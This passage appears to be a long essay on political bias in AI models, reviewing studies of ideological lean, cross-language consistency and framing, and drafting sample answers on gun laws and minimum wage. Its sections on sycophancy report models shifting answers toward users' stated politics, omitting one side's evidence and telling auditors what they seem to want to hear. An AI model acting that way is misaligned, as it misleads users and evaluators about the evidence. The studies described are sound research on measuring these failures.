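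The direction of an assistant's errors can also depend on who is asking. Suppose an assistant tells gun owners that shall-issue laws are safe and tells gun-control campaigners that these laws are dangerous. It may look neutral on average, yet each group hears a false consensus for its own side. Evaluators therefore need to test separately for a fixed political lean and for a tendency to follow the user.

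### Economic findings that suit one side

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for a fixed political lean in language models. They used 10,490 findings from papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the sign of the effect (positive, negative, none or mixed). Four language models then labelled the signs that a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. These expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published sign matched the pro-government expectation in 507 of these, the pro-market expectation in 371 and neither in the other 178.

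The researchers asked 20 models to predict the published sign from the setting, the cause and the outcome. These are the averages and some individual results:

| Models | Correct when the result fitted pro-government expectations | Correct when it fitted pro-market expectations | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 |
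| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

Seventeen models did better when the result fitted pro-government expectations. The exceptions were the last three in the table. The gap was generally smaller in more recent models and varied by field, from 20.2 points in health and 14.7 in welfare to 1.0 in trade, though only 38 findings concerned trade.

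To check whether the pro-market results were harder to predict, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, then matched findings from the two groups by field and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5.

### How much of the gap is political?

The answer key uses the sign reported in one published paper, which doesn't settle what the effect is. For example, economists using nearly the same data on the minimum wage have published conflicting results, so a model could lose marks for agreeing with a paper that the key doesn't use. Language models extracted the signs, and economists who checked a sample of the findings that the researchers had kept approved 86.6 per cent of them.

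The ideological labels are also open to question. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of them and each accepted more than 93 per cent, but accepting a label is easier than producing the same one independently. The labelling models' input also included each paper's title, which can reveal the result.

A larger problem is that 57.7 per cent of the signs in the key fitted pro-government expectations. Imagine a student who knows 30 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest in the same proportions as the key. The student would be right on

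0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4 per cent

of the pro-government results and

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6 per cent

of the pro-market ones. The 20 models averaged 70.3 and 59.8 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the models could also answer "none" or "mixed", but it shows that the average gap could arise without any political preference. A model that had learned what economics journals usually report, and guessed accordingly, would produce it. Matching by difficulty doesn't rule this out, since the student would guess the same way on the matched questions.

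Guessing can't fully explain the gaps, though. It would give a student with Qwen 3-8B's overall score a gap of about 10 points, half the model's. Lee and colleagues also compared two Qwen models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Both became more accurate, which should have narrowed any gap caused by guessing, but their gaps widened from 9.9 to 20.3 points and from 11.5 to 16.4. This is the best evidence in the study that some models have a real political lean.

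Many models, especially open ones, were less reliable when published results favoured the market, which matters to users whatever the cause. The models were predicting results they hadn't seen, so the study doesn't show that assistants misreport papers they have read. An assistant that looks up the research has less need to guess. The study also doesn't show that the models' predictions lean away from the truth, because journals may favour some results.

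### Carrying a finding into the wrong setting

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the collection of findings, identified an error that could favour either side. The study gave 19 models a published finding from one setting and asked them to predict the sign of the same or a similar effect in another. One example pairs a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, with a subsidised insurance exchange called CommCare.

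The two published signs differed in 124 of the 415 pairs. On those pairs, including the first finding lowered the models' accuracy from 55.8 to 44.3 per cent. Where the signs agreed, it raised accuracy from 83.3 to 87.7 per cent. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both groups, so the extra text can explain only part of the drop where the signs differed. The models seem to have treated a relevant result as a precedent even where it didn't apply.

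The task is hard for people too. Three economists who answered a small sample of the questions were right on 47 per cent of the pairs with different signs, compared with 36 per cent for the closed models on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was right on 81 per cent of all 124 such pairs.

An assistant would make the same mistake if it applied a study of shall-issue permits to permitless carry. It should say what would have to be similar for the result to carry over, and check the study itself. When the researchers deliberately misreported the first finding, in 49 per cent of cases the models' predictions depended on which false sign they saw. A user who misremembers a study can therefore change an assistant's answer without expressing any opinion.

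### Sceptical users

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found that three small open models did not retreat to false balance when users doubted established findings. The tests, run in July, covered climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often with a strong sceptic as with a neutral user. Qwen2.5-7B asserted it somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B barely changed.

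Llama was less steady in other tests. Its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. As pressure about climate change grew over five turns, it stated established facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. These models are much less capable than the assistants most people use.

An assistant that becomes firmer when a user expresses doubt does little harm if the consensus is sound. On shall-issue laws, the same reaction would lead it to say "certainly" instead of "probably" just because the user had expressed doubt.

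In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested newer models in 7,500 scripted conversations, with the user's politics assigned at random. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the models from DeepSeek and Mistral gave climate sceptics almost the same answers as everyone else. But on a scale where 10 is full agreement with the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 when given no information about the user and 6.8 with strong sceptics. Google's Gemma took a position in only just over half of its answers to sceptics.

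Answers about abortion varied more with the user's politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude declined to take a position with nearly everyone, but took one in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives. Most of these systems were therefore consistent across users on settled science, but less consistent on a question of values. Disputed policy effects fall somewhere between the two, and Timoneda didn't test any.

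### Users with an opinion on policy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for policy evidence in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality rules were followed by a 22 per cent rise in new renewable-energy projects and a 12 per cent rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. They asked 13 models to comment, sometimes adding the user's opinion or a description of the user's political group.

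| What the model saw | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 9% | 18% |
| Plus the user's political group | 20% | 30% |
| Plus the user's opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Plus both | 39% | 49% |

The omissions are more worrying than a change of tone, because a reader can't weigh evidence that the assistant leaves out. Other AI models graded the answers, and their ratings of political stance agreed only moderately with people's, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The models also responded to different cues, so a developer who tested only one cue could miss the problem. Llama-3.3-70B moved most in response to a stated opinion and relatively little in response to a group label. Kimi K2.5 was the most sensitive to labels and moved away from stated opinions.

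Sycophancy also makes a fixed lean harder to measure. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When told nothing about the user, the models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked what the anonymous user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, so part of their apparent lean may come from a guess about who is asking.

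The pattern in debates appears to be the opposite. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models ended up adopting 68 per cent of the progressive positions that users argued for and 27 per cent of the conservative ones. The results are compatible if models usually start on the left, because a conservative label can then shift them further, while someone arguing for a progressive position has less persuading to do.

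Step-by-step reasoning may make assistants less likely to agree with a question's slant. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), it nearly eliminated this tendency in Claude Sonnet on debate topics such as fracking. The model still changed its answers when given evidence for or against a position.

### The same question in another language

An assistant should describe the research on a gun law the same way in Spanish and English. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages for their study *Clash of Languages*. Each model wrote supporting, opposing and neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two kinds.

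Language, mostly in combination with topic, explained 62 per cent of the systematic variation, compared with 12 per cent for the model. But systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. The other 88 per cent came from differences between passages written by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. No language was consistently more conservative than another. The researchers used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the language effect could come from the translators' choice of words.

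Some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, in each of the country's four national languages. Consistency ranged from 50 per cent for a Mistral model to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4.

### A simple symmetry test

Anyone can test an assistant by asking the same question with the political direction reversed. Start one conversation with "Do shall-issue laws raise violent crime?" and another with "Do shall-issue laws reduce violent crime?", and ask each time for the probability of a rise. The research is the same, so the probability should be too. Then repeat the question as a gun owner and as a gun-control campaigner. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

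| Version | Stated chance that the laws raise violent crime |
|---|---|
| "Do they raise violent crime?" | 80% |
| "Do they reduce violent crime?" | 76% |
| Asked by a gun owner | 62% |
| Asked by a gun-control campaigner | 90% |

The 4-point gap could easily be noise, but the 28-point gap suggests that the assistant is following the user. Because wording strongly affects the answers, the tester should try each version in about ten phrasings and compare the averages. Loaded terms need a separate check. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that changes such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of comparisons for open models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones.

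An assistant with a fixed political lean could give every user the same wrong number, so these questions won't reveal it. To find a lean, the tester needs pairs of studies with the same design and precision, one with a result the left would welcome and one with a result the right would. The assistant may have good reason to doubt a study that conflicts with other research, so the tester needs pairs on many topics, with the wider research favouring each side about equally often. If the assistant then called the evidence strong for 70 of 100 results that suit the left and 50 of 100 that suit the right, it would probably lean left.

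In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a large test with paired subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They scored whether a model framed both subjects in the same way and, separately, whether its answers were useful, so that a model that hedged everything would not score well on both. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent for consistent framing and 76 per cent for usefulness. Training a small Qwen model on both measures raised its framing score from 21 to 62 per cent and its usefulness score from 52 to 95 per cent, so more even treatment doesn't have to mean more hedging. Like Anthropic's paired requests, though, the test doesn't account for how strong the evidence is on each side.

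## Sample answers to four policy questions

An assistant could treat gun owners and gun-control campaigners the same way and still tell both too little. The proposed procedure below, which draws on all three views, covers what an answer should contain. Nobody has tested it on readers.

1. Separate the factual question from the value question. "Should my state have a red-flag law?" includes a factual question about deaths, which research can address. It also includes a question about when a court may take someone's guns, which research can't settle.
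2. Work out which policy, comparison and outcome the user means. If the user names a state, check what its law says. RAND keeps a database of state gun laws, but the January 2026 update ran only to September 2025.
3. Find the latest systematic review and give its date. Then look for important studies published since.
4. State the direction of the effect, its size and the certainty of the evidence.
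5. Give the strongest dissent and the reason for it, with space in proportion to the evidence behind it. A popular claim with poor evidence gets a clause.
6. Say what nobody knows yet.
7. Leave the value judgement to the user. Usually this just means not recommending anything.

All of this won't fit in two sentences. The assistant should start with the parts that would most change the reader's mind and offer the rest on request, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging answers.

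### Do child-access laws reduce firearm deaths among young people?

> These laws, which penalise people who leave guns where children can get them, very probably reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among the young. RAND's 2026 review gives this finding its top rating. For people of all ages, the best estimate is about 6 per cent fewer firearm deaths, but it is unclear whether the laws work by changing how owners store their guns.

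"Very probably" reflects the rating for young people and the 97 per cent probability that Schell and colleagues calculated for all ages. "Almost certainly" would be too strong, because that probability doesn't allow for mistakes in the model. RAND's ratings don't include effect sizes, so the assistant has to take the 6 per cent from a different study. Without the words "for people of all ages", readers would assume that figure described children.

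Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues raise the doubt about storage in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (2026). They analysed a survey of 2,264 gun owners because nobody had established whether the laws affect storage. If deaths fell in states where owners kept storing guns as before, something other than the law may have been responsible. The type of law also seems to matter. Napoletano reports that the evidence is strongest for laws aimed at negligent storage itself, rather than at punishing someone after a child has used the gun. If a user's state has the second type, an assistant should say that the evidence for it is weaker.

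The answer gives no dissent, because there is no comparable body of evidence on the other side, and even RAND's permissive and restrictive experts differed less on these laws than on most others. An assistant that felt obliged to find an opponent might produce this falsely balanced version:

> Experts are divided over child-access laws. Supporters say the laws keep guns away from children, while opponents say they burden responsible owners and make it harder to defend a home.

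The answer makes a disagreement about values look like one about whether the laws prevent deaths. The opponents' points are about liberty and self-defence, and someone could accept them and still believe that the laws save young people's lives. A fact-checker might still pass the second sentence, because people do make both arguments.

### Do shall-issue laws raise violent crime?

It is just as easy to make a disputed finding sound settled:

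> Research shows that shall-issue laws increase violent crime by 13 to 15 per cent. RAND has confirmed this, and only the gun lobby disputes it.

The range comes from one team's study. RAND's reviewers rate the research as a whole, so their rating doesn't confirm any particular figure. And "only the gun lobby" invites the reader to dismiss the critics because of who they are, when at least one of their objections is still open. A better answer would be:

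> Shall-issue laws probably raise violent crime compared with laws that let officials refuse a permit, perhaps by around 10 per cent after ten years. RAND's 2026 review gives this finding its top rating for research on gun laws. But some researchers think other causes explain the rise, and a careful 2024 analysis could not rule out the possibility that the laws have no effect.

"Probably" applies to the direction of the effect and "perhaps" to its size, which is less certain. The answer includes "for research on gun laws" because the rating compares these findings with one another and not with drug trials. Rosanna Smart of RAND defined "supportive" evidence more plainly to Governing, a magazine about state and local government, as a "relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings". An assistant could use that definition, though it sounds stricter than RAND's written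 rule. "Could not rule out zero" is more accurate than "found no effect", since the 2024 estimate was well above zero.

If the user asks for more, the assistant could expand the answer into a paragraph with citations:

> Shall-issue laws probably do increase violent crime. From a rough reading of the estimates, I think violent crime is about 10 per cent higher ten years after a state adopts such a law than it would have been if officials could still refuse permits. RAND's 2026 review, which covers studies published up to the end of 2024, gives its top rating to the finding that these laws increase violent crime. The best-known study, by Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), estimated a rise of 13 to 15 per cent. Moody and Marvell (2019) used the same method, found no significant effect overall, and objected that the earlier study had not allowed for other causes of crime. Donohue's team replied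 that its critics had wrongly used states with such laws for comparison, which is a serious error but doesn't settle the point about other causes. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) later estimated a rise of about 15 per cent, with a margin of error that included zero. There is little good evidence that the laws reduce violent crime. Researchers also know very little about how often people use guns to scare off attackers. Whether the freedom to carry a gun would justify a rise of this size is for you to judge.

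The paragraph leaves out some dissent. The Manhattan Institute suggests that the policy may not matter much, because legal gun-carriers seldom commit crimes and may also be unlikely to become victims. That is a reason to expect a small effect, not a measurement of one. The NRA's *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024) describes a paper from that May in which Moody and Lott dispute claims that carry laws increase gun theft and make the police less effective. Moody and Lott's paper belongs in an answer to "why would these laws raise crime?", alongside the study by Donohue and others that linked the laws to gun theft.

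### Do red-flag laws reduce deaths?

> Red-flag laws, which let a court temporarily remove a dangerous person's guns, may reduce suicides. RAND's 2026 review found limited evidence that they do, and a newer study also suggests this. Nobody yet knows whether the laws reduce homicides or mass shootings.

The answer uses "may" because the rating is "limited", and it treats suicide separately from other deaths because the evidence differs. County Health Rankings' *Extreme Risk Protection Order (ERPO) laws* also separates them. It says states with these laws "may have greater reductions" in firearm suicides, and lists fewer homicides and mass shootings as possible benefits that did not affect its rating.

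The newer study appeared after RAND's cut-off. Reduce the Risk's *UCLA Luskin* (2026), a notice on a California government website, says that researchers compared four states that passed red-flag laws with eight that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced firearm suicides by 3.79 per 100,000 people, or 675 in total. Reduce the Risk's *Weill Cornell Medicine* (2026) says that suicides by other means did not change, so there was no sign of people switching methods.

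The sample answer mentions the direction of this result but not its size, which is hard to believe. The national rate of firearm suicide is only about 8 per 100,000, so a fall of 3.79 would cut it nearly in half. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (2024) used records of 4,583 people subject to these orders and estimated that it takes 17 or 23 orders to prevent one suicide, depending on the calculation. At those rates, preventing 675 suicides would take roughly 11,500 to 15,500 orders. An assistant should check whether the four states issued close to that many before it quotes the 675.

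An assistant that relied on an old review might instead say:

> Red-flag laws do not work. RAND reviewed the research and found it inconclusive.

RAND has raised its rating for suicide since 2020, when it called the evidence on these laws inconclusive. The answer would have been wrong even then, because "inconclusive" meant that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the laws had an effect. Even a result close to zero seldom justifies "does not". Santesso and colleagues showed people a result of 2 more hip fractures per 1,000, with a range from 2 fewer to 6 more. Between 35 and 40 per cent rejected the wording "does not reduce", while 20 per cent rejected "results in little to no difference".

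An assistant could easily make the same mistake with a study of Californian handgun owners by saying that it found no effect. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* estimates 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 owners, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.7 fewer to 1.25 more. The result isn't statistically significant, but most of the interval lies on the side of fewer suicides.

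### Does a moderate minimum-wage rise cost jobs?

"Moderate" could mean almost anything, so the assistant has to choose a size and say what it chose:

> A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage probably eliminates few jobs. For American teenagers, who are among the workers most likely to be affected, two prominent estimates of the fall in employment are 0.1 and 1.5 per cent. According to a 2022 review, US research clearly leans towards some job loss, but economists who compare only nearby states find almost none.

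"Few" is a judgement, so the answer includes the two figures so that readers can judge for themselves. The phrase "among the most exposed" is there to keep readers from applying the teenage figures to all workers. California's fast-food law raised the minimum wage by 25 per cent, so a user asking about that law needs a different answer.

The sources in this answer are less independent than they look. Neumark helped write both the 2022 review and the study with the larger estimate, while Dube helped write the study with the smaller one and later reviewed the research for the British government. A longer answer should cite both reviews and mention these connections, because a reader might otherwise take the review as an outsider's verdict on the dispute. Mentioning them doesn't accuse anyone of bias, since people who review a field have often worked in it.

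A more timid assistant might write:

> The effects of raising the minimum wage may depend on many factors. Some workers could lose jobs or hours, while others might benefit.

One can test an answer like this by imagining that the research had come out differently. If economists had found that a 10 per cent rise eliminated a fifth of teenage jobs, or none, the assistant could have used the same words, so the reader has learned nothing about the evidence. "It depends" is useful only if the assistant says what the effect depends on, such as the size of the rise and which workers are counted.

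### Where the three camps would still edit the answers

On balance, "probably" is the better word in the shall-issue answer, provided that the assistant explains what it is comparing. The red-flag answer uses "may", and if both answers used it, readers couldn't tell that RAND rates the evidence on shall-issue laws much more highly. Advocates of formal grades would object to "probably", because in GRADE that word is reserved for moderate certainty, and the illustrative GRADE rating for closely related findings was low or very low. They would write "may raise", or say that the evidence is very uncertain. They have a point, because a user who asks the same assistant about a drug and a gun law will expect "probably" to mean the same thing each time.

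Their other edit is a clear improvement. Santesso and colleagues recommend absolute numbers because percentages can mislead. A treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16 per cent prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 would otherwise have one, but 32 if 200 would. In a state with 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people, a 10 per cent rise means 40 more per 100,000. RAND calculated that the 11 per cent difference between the strictest and loosest combinations of three gun laws would mean 4,475 fewer firearm deaths a year nationwide.

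People who prefer probabilities would object most to "may reduce suicides", because it is vague. A rough calculation from the Californian interval gives a 93 per cent chance that red-flag laws reduced suicide among handgun owners, but this allows only for chance error in one study. For shall-issue laws, RAND's published probability is about firearm deaths, while the question is about violent crime. An assistant should add a published probability when it fits the question and name the model behind it. When none fits, using a word is more honest than making up a probability.

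People who think assistants should withhold a verdict might leave the child-access answer unchanged, since OpenAI and Anthropic both want assistants to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. They would delete "probably" from the shall-issue answer and open with what RAND concluded and who disagrees. Their best objection is to the figure of 10 per cent, which doesn't come from any review. It is a judgement, made by discounting the main estimates of 9 to 15 per cent because the method may not have removed every other cause of crime. The longer paragraph labels it "my rough reading", and the two-sentence answer should also make clear that it is a judgement. Without the figure, readers would have only the higher published estimates, with no allowance for their likely bias.

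### Rules for citing the research

An assistant should cite a review before any single study. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) warn that writers who describe results study by study may favour some findings without good reason. The danger is greater for an assistant, which may cite the studies that its search returned first. Some guidance for scientists recommends instead that they cite the original paper, so that the people who made a discovery get the credit. An assistant can do both by using the review to describe the strength of the evidence and naming the study that produced a particular number.

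Anyone citing a review still needs to ask how the reviewers combined the studies. McKenzie and Brennan call it "unacceptable" to count how many results are statistically significant, and RAND's published rules depend partly on such counts. But RAND's reviewers also judge each study's methods, so the use of counts is a reason to read their explanation, not to ignore their rating.

An assistant should also never cite a dissent without its reply. A 2022 article in the magazine Reason attacked RAND's review. A video version drew more than a million views, according to Hughes (2026) in *A Lack of Reason about RAND*, written for a site that campaigns against the gun lobby. RAND's Andrew Morral answered within days in a Twitter thread that received 25 likes. An assistant that searched for criticism of RAND would probably find the article and miss the answer. The rule applies to both sides, so an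 assistant that cites Bondy's team against Moody and Lott should mention that Moody and Lott replied. It can stop following an exchange when the replies no longer add new arguments. If it finds no reply, it should say so.

The last rule is never to infer a consensus from a count of papers. The Reason article claimed that only 123 of 27,900 publications on gun laws, or 0.4 per cent, were rigorous enough for RAND to include. According to Hughes, most of the papers in RAND's search had nothing to do with gun policy, and some were about nail guns or devices that physicists use to fire particles. Only 357 were relevant, so RAND included 34 per cent of them.

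The article also said that only 18 of 722 hypotheses showed a benefit from gun control, no more than chance would produce. Morral counted 651 statistical tests and found that 163 were significant, when chance would produce about 33. That is a good answer to the claim about chance, but it doesn't show that the laws work, because at least 39 results showed harm from gun control and false positives are common in this field. With either count, readers still have to judge which studies to believe.

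Counting significant results can also hide a real effect. McKenzie and Brennan give the example of two studies with identical estimates, of which only the larger is statistically significant. A reviewer who counted significant results would record one study for the treatment and one against. More studies can make this worse. The best model that Schell's team tested had a 21 per cent chance of detecting a change of 1,000 deaths a year. If ten independent studies each had that chance, the probability that most of them would detect the change would be less than 1 per cent. An assistant could then truthfully report that "most studies found no significant effect" of a law that saved 1,000 lives a year.

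McKenzie and Brennan allow reviewers to count the direction of results, ignoring significance, when better information is missing. Even a large majority can be weak evidence. If eight of ten independent studies estimated a harmful effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. A similar majority among gun studies is weaker still, because they share the same fifty states and so aren't independent. McKenzie and Brennan also warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are often informal counts with no stated rule. The minimum-wage answer comes close to such a count, since the 2022 review reached its conclusion largely by counting negative estimates. The answer is acceptable because it uses the count only for the direction of the effect and gives the size separately.
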